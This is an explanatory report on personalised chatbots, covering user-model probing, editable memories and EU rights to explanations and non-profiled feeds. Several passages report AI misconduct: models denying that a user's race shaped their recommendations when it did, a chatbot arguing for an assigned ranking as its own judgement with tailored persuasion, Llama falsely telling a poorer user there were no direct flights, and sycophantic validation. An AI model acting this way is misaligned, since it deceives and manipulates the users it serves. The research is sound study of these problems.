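| The prompt | Picks the best of ten models' replies | 54% |
| The user's tastes | Gives her the same model for every prompt | 55% |
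| The prompt and her tastes | Picks the best of ten models' replies | 65% |
| Her tastes | Describes them to Gemini in plain language | 68% |
| 40 of her past choices | Picks a model before any of them replies | 53% |

These figures are predictions, because nobody voted on the chosen replies. The researchers scored them with the same estimates of taste they had used to choose them. They also did not follow individual voters over time, so some of the apparent differences between people may be changes in what one person wants from day to day. In that case, tailoring replies to the user would help less than the 65% suggests. Having ten replies to choose from also accounts for part of the gain. When the system used the user's tastes to pick from ten replies by Gemini alone, it still won 61% of the time.

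In a test of only 100 prompts, describing the user's tastes in plain language worked about as well as the system that picked among ten models, which won 65%. This is encouraging for transparency because a user could read and correct a description in words, unlike a profile made of numbers. However, Fradkin and colleagues wrote the descriptions from the simulated users' exact tastes, and real people may not know, or bother to say, what they like.

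The study covers tastes in things like formatting and tone. It does not show that personalisation helps people whose moral values conflict, or that people benefit more from the answers they prefer.

### Personalisation and repeated use

People may also change as they keep using a personalised chatbot. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. The control version kept nothing from one day to the next. The memory version received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the survey version received a summary of a long questionnaire the participant had filled in beforehand. Both personalised versions also had guidance on how to tailor their advice to this information.

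Participants noticed the difference and rated both personalised versions as knowing them much better. But most of the changes over the week occurred in all three groups:

| Outcome | Average change per day | Difference that personalisation made |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 points | None detected |
| Perceived competence | +0.14 points | None detected |
| Perceived usefulness | +0.14 points | None detected |
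| Willingness to take its advice | +0.08 points | Lower on the first day in both personalised groups |
| Personal details shared in a conversation | +0.16 | Rose faster in the memory group |

Closeness rose by about 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth, whether or not the chatbot knew anything about the person. If the researchers had studied only a personalised version, they might have credited personalisation with that rise. But because every group used a chatbot, the trial cannot separate the effect of the conversations from that of getting used to the daily routine.

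Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people took less advice on the first day because a chatbot that already seems to know them feels intrusive. That does not easily explain the memory group's result, because its chatbot had no memories yet. The chatbot did have the same instructions about how to personalise, and the researchers acknowledge that these may have caused the difference.

The memory group disclosed more than the other groups but did not describe their conversations as more intimate. This raises a privacy concern, because they may have told the system more than they realised. The finding was exploratory and was not corrected for the many outcomes tested, so it needs to be replicated. People in the control and memory groups also became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, while those in the survey group did not. The trial used only facts that people had volunteered,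 so it doesn't show what happens when a chatbot acts on its own inferences.

### When the stated reason is not the cause

The woman looking for a flat could ask the chatbot why it suggested those areas. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) tested how far people can trust the reply. They generated about 120,000 requests for advice on American universities or on neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race, some hinted at it through dialect or by mentioning an organisation or pastime associated with one group, and the rest gave no hint.

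The researchers looked up the racial make-up of each recommended place in government statistics. Stating a race shifted the recommendations most, towards places with more people of that race. Mentioning an organisation or pastime associated with a race shifted them less, but consistently. Dialect alone had little effect. The researchers then asked the models, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" The table shows the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users.

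| Model | No hint of race in the request | Model did not acknowledge race | Model acknowledged race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |

The models usually reported the influence of race when it was largest, which was mostly after users stated their race explicitly. When the models denied any influence, their recommendations still differed by 3 to 7 percentage points from what a user who gave no hint of race would have received. A denial was therefore some evidence that race had a smaller effect, but it did not show that race had no effect.

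Some of the denials may have been true. If a user mentions volunteering for a charity, a model may suggest the areas where the charity works for reasons unrelated to the user's race. The study compares averages, so it cannot show which denials were false. The models also date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them. Even so, the result shows why users should not treat a chatbot's explanation of its answer as a record of how it produced that answer.

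Turning personalisation off would also have treated users differently. The models' default recommendations were much like those they gave users who revealed that they were White. Other users had to reveal more about themselves to get advice that fitted them.

### A full account can expose private inferences

Suppose the chatbot told the woman that it left out the expensive areas near the lake because her spelling suggested a low income. Even if that was the real reason, the guess about her income might be wrong, the explanation might insult her, and a flatmate might read it over her shoulder. If the system keeps a record of every such inference so that it can explain itself later, somebody could steal or demand that record.

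ChatGPT lets users read a summary of its memories, but OpenAI says this summary may leave out details that are "less relevant, unsuitable for the summary", or drawn from sources it does not list separately. When a user shares a conversation through a link, the list of memories behind an answer is not included. Hiding that list from other people is sensible, but leaving an unsuitable inference out of the user's own summary is harder to defend, because it may be the one she most needs to correct.

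Hiding the user model does not keep it private. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, studied agents that deal with other people on a user's behalf. They found that an outsider could infer private facts about the user from the agent's choices, without access to its memory. For example, if an agent accepts only meeting rooms with step-free access, an outsider might infer something about its user's health. Stronger defences reduced how much outsiders could infer but made the agent less useful to its user.

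Some of the privacy risk comes from personalisation itself and would remain even if the system explained nothing. A reasonable approach is to give the user the full explanation and reveal as little as possible to other people. This is easier on a personal phone than on a family computer or an employer's account.

### No shared system to check

When everyone uses the same chatbot with the same settings, a journalist who finds a slanted answer can publish the prompt for readers to try. If the chatbot has months of memories about each reader, they may all get different answers, and nobody can tell whether the slant is a general fault or a result of the journalist's own history with the chatbot. In Fradkin and colleagues' simulation, the system that chose models based on both the prompt and the user picked its most-used model for only 29% of replies, so an audit of that model alone would have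 missed most of what users saw.

This also weakens companies' tests for political bias. Results from a new account may not reflect how the same model answers someone whose politics it has learned.

One way to recover a shared account is to measure the effect of a user characteristic across many conversations. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, did this at OpenAI by replaying real users' prompts with different stored names. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. A language model compared the replies, and the researchers checked its judgements against those of a varied group of people. They found no significant difference in quality between replies to names typical of different genders or races. They did find stereotyped differences, most often in open-ended writing such as stories, but later stages of training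 greatly reduced them.

The method can reveal a pattern that no single user would notice. The study covered only names, two genders and four racial groups, and the language model's judgements matched people's less closely for some racial stereotypes than for gender. Eloundou and colleagues note that outsiders cannot directly reproduce the results because the conversations are private. They published instructions for applying the method to other prompts, so outsiders can check the general pattern but not what happened to real users.

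### Explanations that persuade without informing

An explanation tailored to its reader is often easier to understand. A nurse, for example, may follow an argument about rent more quickly if it refers to her shifts. But tailoring can also make an argument more convincing without adding any evidence.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with a chatbot running on GPT-5.4, and rank them again. The researchers had assigned the chatbot one of the six possible rankings and told it to present that ranking as its own judgement. For half the participants, the chatbot tied every argument to their lives, such as their job, age, income or values. The evidence and the order of the arguments were the same for everyone.

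Among people who heard tailored arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of those who heard ordinary ones. Those who heard tailored arguments tended to move towards the chatbot's ranking. They recognised the tailoring and felt more influenced, but did not rate the chatbot as more correct, intelligent or trustworthy. In a separate test, matching the chatbot's style to people's personalities had no reliable effect on rankings.

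None of the chatbot's arguments could faithfully explain its recommendation, because the researchers' rota had determined it. The participants learned this only afterwards. The study therefore shows people responding to reasons that suited them but were unrelated to how the system reached its view. It doesn't show that they chose worse, since all six rankings were defensible. The chatbot also had instructions to argue for one ranking throughout, which an ordinary assistant would not normally have.

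Other experiments suggest that tailoring has weaker or less consistent effects. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested 407 people on an invented scenario, so that they could have no prior opinion about it. The researchers varied the assistant's warmth and whether it framed its message around the person's interests and background. The cues that changed how persuaded people were did not detectably change how much they relied on the assistant. Even without personalisation, people were more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, so an untailored chatbot is not a harmless baseline.

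*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a finding by Danry and colleagues that explanations designed to mislead can persuade people more than accurate ones.

More detailed explanations may not help users feel in control. In *The Transparency Paradox*, 557 business students made decisions for an organisation with the help of AI recommendations. Those who saw detailed reasons rated their autonomy at 3.73 on average, against 3.84 for those who saw minimal ones. The difference was small (0.19 standard deviations), and it was reversed among people who scored high on openness to experience, a personality trait that includes intellectual curiosity. A lower rating also does not necessarily mean less control, because someone who has just read a strong case for one option may feel less free to reject it but be better able to judge it.

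*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason for caution about fitting explanations to each user's personality, even if reactions depend on it. In the study, 149 people reviewed a system that flagged toxic comments and highlighted the words that had influenced it most. Of the characteristics examined, including gender, experience with AI and five personality traits, only age and openness were related to how well people actually understood the explanations. The task was simple, so this does not rule out adapting an explanation to whether the reader is a doctor or a patient.

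A system can also adapt the style of an explanation while checking its content. *PONTE* (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains predictions such as a person's risk of diabetes or of defaulting on a loan. A standard tool first calculates how much each input contributed to the prediction. A language model then turns the result into prose that is as detailed and technical as the reader prefers. Software compares every figure in the prose with the tool's output and sends the text back for correction if they disagree.

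This would stop the language model from telling a nervous borrower that her debts counted for less than they did, but the model could still emphasise whatever she would find most convincing. The approach also assumes that the tool described the prediction correctly. The researchers tested it on people in only two studies, with 3 and 17 participants. A chatbot is also harder to explain than a loan model, because it has no fixed list of inputs whose contributions a tool could add up.

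### Showing users what the network infers

Researchers can read a chatbot's model of its user from its internal activity, instead of relying on the chatbot's own explanations. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this with a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They looked for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

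1. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user was, for example, an older adult or a person with little schooling.
2. They ran these conversations through Llama and recorded its internal activity as a list of 5,120 numbers, x, at each layer of the network.
3. For each category they trained a probe, a simple formula that turns those numbers into a probability: p = σ(θ · x). Here θ is a list of learned weights, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.
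4. To change the user model, they trained a second set of probes and added a multiple of a probe's direction, v, to the activity: x + Nv. A larger N pushes the network harder towards treating the user as, say, wealthy.

The best reading probes identified the right category in 94% to 98% of conversations kept back for testing. The researchers then put 30 questions to Llama for each characteristic, chosen because the answers might depend on it. When they shifted the user model in opposite directions, GPT-4 matched the answers to the right kind of user 93% to 100% of the time.

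In one test, a user asked about getting to Hawaii. Llama first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. This gave the poorer user false information, which goes beyond adapting the tone or choosing a suitable option.

The finished dashboard, called TalkTuner, appears beside the chat. It shows each inferred characteristic with a confidence percentage, and the user can set any of them to a different value and get a new answer. The woman in Chicago could set her inferred income to high and see whether the lakeside areas appeared. A faithful explanation has to pass this kind of test, and she could run it without knowing anything about neural networks.

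Nineteen people tried the dashboard. They generally welcomed it, and said it made them feel more in control and helped them notice biased answers. Most were students or researchers with a scientific or technical background, so other users might find it confusing, or dislike seeing a machine's estimate of their social class.

The probes may also have learned stereotypes of older or poorer people, because their training conversations came from language models playing a type of person. The researchers dropped non-binary gender because the generated conversations confused it with sexual orientation. Making a large change to the network's representation of a characteristic shows that the characteristic can affect an answer, but not that it did so at its original strength. *What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues, addresses this last problem with a statistical method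 for tracing causes through the network, and reports similar user models in several open chatbots.

The work gives good evidence that open models contain usable models of their users, but only preliminary evidence that dashboards help people. A dashboard also shows only the characteristics its designers thought to look for. Users of ChatGPT or Claude cannot build their own, because they have no access to the model's internal activity.

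### Asking a model to state its assumptions

It takes much less work to ask the model what it assumes about the user before it answers. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to list their most likely assumptions about the person who wrote a message, or to score that person on nine dimensions, such as seeking emotional support. When people described personal conflicts, the models often assumed that these people wanted validation.

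To see whether the assumptions were sensible, annotators read 90 messages, each with three of the model's assumptions, and chose the best. They picked the model's top-ranked assumption more than 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, though the difference was statistically significant for only two of the models. They rated the accuracy of the chosen assumptions between 3.7 and 4.3 out of 5 for the three strongest models. However, annotators could judge only what seemed likely from the message, and the person who wrote it might have disagreed.

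The researchers also tested whether the stated assumptions were connected to what caused the answers. They trained probes to find the internal activity associated with each assumption, then changed that activity and measured how much the model flattered the user. Most changes had the expected effect, but changing the activity linked to "seeking objectivity" had the opposite effect, so a plain reading of an assumption can mislead.

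This evidence is stronger than what usually supports a chatbot's explanation, because the researchers intervened in the network instead of relying on its output. It supports a general link between assumptions and flattery, but does not establish that a particular stated assumption caused a particular answer. A stated assumption may still help the user. Cheng and colleagues found that people expect more objective answers from an AI than from another person who gets the same question. A user who reads "you are probably looking for reassurance" can reply that she wants an honest opinion, whether or not the statement accurately describes what the model would otherwise have done.

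### Memories that users can edit

Stored memories are easier to show to users than a model's internal activity because many are already in words. ChatGPT began showing "memory sources" on 5 May 2026, according to Devicebase's *Memory sources and more personalized responses in ChatGPT* (2026). Below a personalised answer, the user may find a list of the past chats, saved notes, files or emails that contributed to it, and can correct or delete some of them. If the list under her flat recommendations includes an old note that she has a car, she can remove the note and ask again.

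Removing information completely takes more work. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and choosing "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place. To be sure a fact is gone, she has to remove it from her saved memories, the summary, her chats, her files and any connected apps. Even with memory turned off, ChatGPT may use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

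The list is also an incomplete explanation. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.5 Instant shows you what it remembered* reports that OpenAI admits the list "may not show every factor that shaped an answer". An inference from the user's spelling in the current conversation is not a stored memory, so the user has no entry to delete. A note on the list may also have had no effect, since a model can receive information and give the same answer it would have given without it. The list is therefore not the full and correct answer that OpenAI asks for in its Model Spec.

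Editable memories are widely used, but that does not show how well they explain answers. OpenAI's help page gives no figures on how often the listed sources actually changed an answer. Researchers could measure this by removing each source in turn and checking whether the answer changes.

### Comparing answers with and without the profile

A user can also ask the same question with and without her profile. ChatGPT offers an "Unpersonalized" temporary chat that ignores memories and custom instructions. If the woman's usual chat leaves out the lakeside areas and the temporary one includes them, her profile may be the reason.

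Researchers use the same comparison to test memory systems. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) judges whether an answer written with memory reflects the user's preferences better than one written without it. It also reports that models without memory correctly answered fewer than 3% of 1,000 questions about users' preferences, such as what style of dining they enjoy, so correct answers depend on memory rather than lucky guesses. The comparison measures whether a system uses the information it has stored, but it does not explain to users why they received a particular answer.

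A single comparison of a chatbot's replies proves little, because they vary by chance. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for "5 simple projects for ece". When the stored name was Anthony, ChatGPT suggested projects in electrical and computer engineering about 95% of the time. When the name was Ashley, about half of ChatGPT's replies were about early childhood education.

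If a user compares one reply under each name, the chance that the two replies are about different subjects is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 50%. If the name had no effect and both subjects were equally likely, the chance would also be 50% (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). One comparison therefore cannot distinguish a large effect from none. With ten replies under each name, the user could expect about five on education for Ashley and at most one or two for Anthony, so the effect would be easy to see.

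Few people will ask a question twenty times, but a company could run the comparison for them and report what changed. It would have to pay for the extra replies, and has little reason to do so unless users or the law demand it. To find out which memory mattered, the company would need more runs, removing one memory each time. This can fail if two memories contain the same information. If a saved note and an old chat both mention the woman's night shifts, removing only one may change nothing, even though together they determined the answer.

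Large-scale tests like OpenAI's show that replaying prompts works for finding average effects, but its value to individual users is much less well tested. Replaying a prompt also leaves the cues in the question itself, so any effect of the woman's dialect or spelling will appear in the answers both with and without her profile. She could rewrite the question in neutral wording, or use a dashboard if her chatbot had one. In Kantharuban and colleagues' study, even the answer to a user who revealed nothing suited some people better than others. She can use the comparison to see what her profile changed, but she still has to decide which answer serves her better.

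## European rights to an explanation and to a feed without profiling

ChatGPT's users can compare answers with and without their stored profile because OpenAI chose to offer that option. European Union law gives people some similar options. They can ask why an automated system made an important decision about them and have the largest social networks show them posts without profiling. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as her interests or reliability.

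Two court cases show what these rights require in practice. In one, an Austrian woman wanted to know why she had failed a credit check. In the other, a Dutch campaign group wanted Facebook and Instagram to stop discarding users' choice of feed.

### A credit check for a €10 phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused the woman, whom the court papers call CK, a contract that cost €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union describes the long dispute that followed.

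CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts a company's use of solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions if, for example, they are needed to enter into a contract with the person or the person consents. The person can then give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had already held that a credit score can count as such a decision when another business relies heavily on it.

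Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. In October 2019 a federal court found that the company had not told CK enough. It had given her a score and said that certain data about her had "equal weighting", but the score suggested her credit was very good. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, thought the company had complied, although it had told CK nothing new. She sued again, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

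### Neither a formula nor a vague summary

In February 2025 the Court ruled that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must also be concise, easy to obtain and easy to understand, because people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The word "actually" brings this close to a right to a faithful explanation, since a plausible account of how credit scores generally work would not be enough.

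An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the company to disclose its mathematical formula, CK's value on each factor and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the law, because most people could not understand them. But a company must still give an explanation, however complex its system is.

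A vague summary is also inadequate. "Equal weighting" did not tell CK how her data had led to a refusal, and it was hard to square with her good score. The Court said that if the real profile differed from the one the company had shown her, the company had to explain how it had arrived at the real one.

For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company scores applicants from 0 to 100 on three factors, averages the scores and accepts anyone who reaches 55:

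| | Actual data | Address in another district | Longer in current job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Address | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Time in current job | 40 | 40 | 55 |
| Average | 50 | 56.7 | 55 |
| Result | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |

The applicant learns more from the second and third columns than from the statement that all three factors count equally. She can check whether the company has her address right and argue that her district should not count against her.

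This kind of explanation can still be selective. Either change in the table would have led to acceptance, so a company that mentioned only her job would be telling the truth while hiding the role of her address. With hundreds of factors, it would have many true statements to choose from. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the company to report the factors that made the most difference.

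### Who may see a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

The same procedure applies to other people's personal data. The expert had also wanted CK to receive a list of scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the company's account. Under the ruling, an authority or court might check it for her.

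This is a sensible compromise, because otherwise a company could avoid explaining anything by calling its method secret. But as with the US rules on federal AI purchases, officials may see more than the person affected. A chatbot user can delete a stored note and ask her question again, but CK cannot rerun her credit score, so she has to trust somebody else to confirm that the explanation is faithful.

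The right is also slow to enforce, and few people would spend years pursuing it over a €10 contract like CK's. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the Austrian decision in CK's favour, and it sent the case back to Vienna.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

CK's right to an explanation depended on the decision being fully automated. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, adds a right that can also apply when a person makes the decision using an AI system's output. Under *Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the person affected can ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

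The right covers only the "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. The fields on the list include employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so someone in CK's position would normally still use the GDPR.

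Suppose an AI system ranks 200 job applicants and a manager interviews the top ten. An applicant ranked 40th could ask what part the ranking played. The employer could answer that the manager did not look below tenth place. That would explain the system's role but not why it ranked her 40th. The right is much stronger if "the main elements of the decision" include the reasons for her rank, but the wording is open to dispute on this point.

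Its start date is also not entirely clear. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed many duties, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

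Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, which does not postpone Article 86, so the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify the Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. Read strictly, this means that no system on the list is legally high-risk before then, so nobody can use the right yet. A looser reading is that the list already identifies the systems, so people can ask for explanations now. The two articles do not settle which reading is correct, so December 2027 is the safer date to rely on.

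### A choice of feed that did not last

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms, including their recommender systems, the software that selects and orders the posts or videos a user sees. Article 27 requires platforms to describe in plain language the main factors their recommender systems use. If a platform offers several ways of ordering posts, users must be able to switch between them at any time, through a control that is easy to reach from the feed. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that does not use profiling.

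Meta offered a feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram, but users had trouble finding it and keeping it switched on. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, sued the company in September 2025. It complained that the apps returned users to the profiled feed whenever they started a new session or moved between sections, and that anyone who chose the other feed lost useful features (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*).

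The organisation asked for a fast-track ruling because the Netherlands was about to hold a parliamentary election. It argued that public debate suffers when people cannot be sure which posts they are seeing and why, according to Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026).

On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta, reasoning that a person who has deliberately chosen one feed does not give up that choice by opening another part of the app. The court found that making her choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and interferes with her autonomy. *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right* (Golunova, 2025) summarises the result as a right to keep a feed that Meta's algorithm does not select.

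The court gave Meta two orders:

1. Keep a user's choice of a non-profiled feed when she moves around the platform, and when she closes and reopens it.
2. Make that choice easy to reach on Facebook's home page, on Instagram's home page in the Android app, and in the Reels video sections of both platforms.

Meta had two weeks to comply, after which it would owe €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. It objected that the changes would take six to twelve months and argued that any order should lapse after the election. Fabbri points out that an order on those terms would have ended before Meta had carried it out.

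### The appeal and the changes

Another ruling in October gave Meta until the end of December. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the first judgment and well after the election, but left roughly 4% of users on the old design while it looked for bugs. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) upheld the orders and kept the penalty at €100,000 a day, but doubled the maximum to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million.

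The appeal did not test the main legal question, because Meta had withdrawn its challenge to the finding that it had broken the DSA. Meta still disputes that finding and plans to contest it in a full trial. The judges rejected one complaint from Bits of Freedom, that Instagram users would not recognise a small downward arrow as a menu of feeds. They did not rule on the missing features because the organisation had not included them in its claim. A platform may therefore still be able to push people back to profiling by making the feed they chose less useful, even if it keeps their choice.

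Bits of Freedom wrote in August that Meta now seemed to be following all the orders (*Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta*, "From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's", 2026). Checking had taken months and help from users and outside experts. Meta released the changes in stages and often showed different groups different versions of a screen, so the testers could not easily tell an experiment or a bug from a failure to comply. The parties still disagree about whether Meta met its deadlines.

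Meta has also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will consider whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The orders protect only users in the Netherlands. In a written answer published by the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government said the district court had interpreted existing EU rules and had not created a stricter Dutch standard. If that is right, users elsewhere in the EU are entitled to the same choice, but a regulator or another court would have to enforce it. Meta says the European Commission and other regulators should handle the matter. According to Fabbri, the Commission had not yet explained in detail what Article 27 requires of a platform's design.

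### Leaving a system without choosing its values

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated the freedom to gather information as part of freedom of expression. Letting people choose a feed and keep that choice supports this freedom, because they can avoid a system that predicts what will hold their attention. But the choice gives them little control over the values of the system they use instead.

A chronological feed, for example, favours accounts that post often. Suppose a woman follows a newspaper that posts 50 times a day and a sister who posts once a week. In a strictly chronological feed, 350 of every 351 posts come from the newspaper. She may care much more about her sister, and a profiled feed might have put her sister's post first. She may want a feed that favours her family without also favouring whatever makes her angry, but the DSA does not entitle her to one.

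The chronological feed is much easier to explain than the profiled one. The post at the top is the newest from the accounts a user follows, and anyone can check this. Bits of Freedom argued in its summons that Meta's profiling systems are largely secret and that users cannot understand them. A user cannot learn from the published list of main factors why she saw a particular post. Turning off profiling therefore gives her more transparency but less personalisation.

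The right to an explanation has a similar limit. If CK learned that her address had counted against her, she could object that nobody should suffer for their neighbours' debts. The company could reply that lenders should use any lawful information that predicts repayment. Reasonable people hold both views. CK could argue hers to a human reviewer, who might reverse the refusal, but the company could keep using addresses for everyone else. Participants in the food charity's project, by comparison, set the weights themselves.

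| Provision | What a person can obtain | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | An explanation of an automated decision and a chance to contest it | Which lawful factors to use, and their weights |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of an AI system's role in a decision | Which system to use, and what it should look for |
| DSA, Article 27 | The main factors behind a feed, and easy access to any alternatives | Which alternatives to offer |
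| DSA, Article 38 | A feed without profiling on the largest platforms | How that feed orders posts |

Explanations can still change a company's values indirectly. If thousands of people learned that their addresses had counted against them, journalists, regulators and legislators could take up the issue. That depends on people using the right and sharing what they learn, since each explanation goes to one person.

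These rights also apply to only some of the systems that influence how people think and live. A chatbot that suggests where a woman should rent a flat does not normally make a decision about her in the GDPR's sense, because she can ignore its advice. If a landlord's software automatically rejected her application, she would have a much stronger claim to an explanation.

### How many people use these options

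There is little public evidence on how many people turn off profiling. Fabbri gives no figures and leaves open whether users will take more control if they are offered it. In August 2025 the Commission invited researchers to bid for a contract to study how users interact with recommender systems, including how often they switch to a feed without profiling.

Even if Meta published its figures, those from before the Dutch changes would be a poor measure of what people wanted. Suppose 20% of users prefer a chronological feed, but the app resets their choice and they restore it in only one session out of ten. Only 2% of all sessions would then use that feed. The design would have hidden nine-tenths of the demand, and an observer might conclude that almost nobody wants the feed. The loss of useful features would lower the figure further.

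The Dutch ruling created a chance to measure this. Since January 2026, users in the Netherlands have been able to make a lasting choice of feed. Researchers could compare how many people use the non-profiled feed there and in neighbouring countries, before and after the change. The 4% of users who kept the old design until March would be a better comparison group if Meta picked them at random. Only Meta has the data for either study.

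Low take-up would be hard to interpret even with a good design, because many people never change a default and some may prefer profiling after trying both feeds. A survey of people who had used each feed for several weeks would help to separate the two groups. If, as Mill thought, the same arrangement can help one person and hinder another, the right matters to those who need it even when few people use it.

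### Letting users pick among independent feeds

A more ambitious proposal is to separate the feed from the platform. The social network would store posts and connections, while outside organisations would offer competing ways to select and order the posts. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford called such services "middleware". A church, a newspaper or a group of researchers could each run one, and users could switch between them without losing their friends or past posts.

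For a pluralist, the main attraction is that people could choose the values behind a feed as well as whether it profiles them. The woman in the earlier example could pick a feed that puts family first. Someone else might choose one that favours posts approved by people who usually disagree with each other, as Community Notes does with notes. This would be a kind of steerable pluralism, and no single company or government would have to decide which ordering is best for everyone. Competition might also improve transparency, since a feed's maker could attract users by publishing its rules.

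The social network Bluesky already lets people subscribe to feeds built by other users and outside developers. A German court has treated user control as legally relevant. Hof (2026), in *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological*, reports that the court named Bluesky and Mastodon, another open network, as examples of services that could keep hosting protection, which limits a company's liability for what its users post. Earlier in 2026, the Court of Justice had set out how national courts should judge the liability of companies that spread content by algorithm. Hof thinks the German court misdescribed Bluesky's feeds but that its reasoning about user control could be useful. If other courts follow it, platforms will have a financial reason to give users more control.

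Independent feeds also have drawbacks. A feed that shows people only what their own group approves of would serve that group's values but hide everyone else's, much as a sycophantic chatbot does. An independent feed might also come without an explanation, because its maker could use a neural network as opaque as Meta's. A personalised feed would need data about what its users read and whom they know, so people would have to trust another organisation with that data. The service would also need funding, and if this came from advertising, the new feeds would have the same incentive to hold people's attention as existing ones.

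If most people never opened the menu of feeds, the platform's default would still shape what they saw. A platform could instead ask each new user to pick from a short public list, with no option preselected. People who disliked the list could look for a feed outside it.
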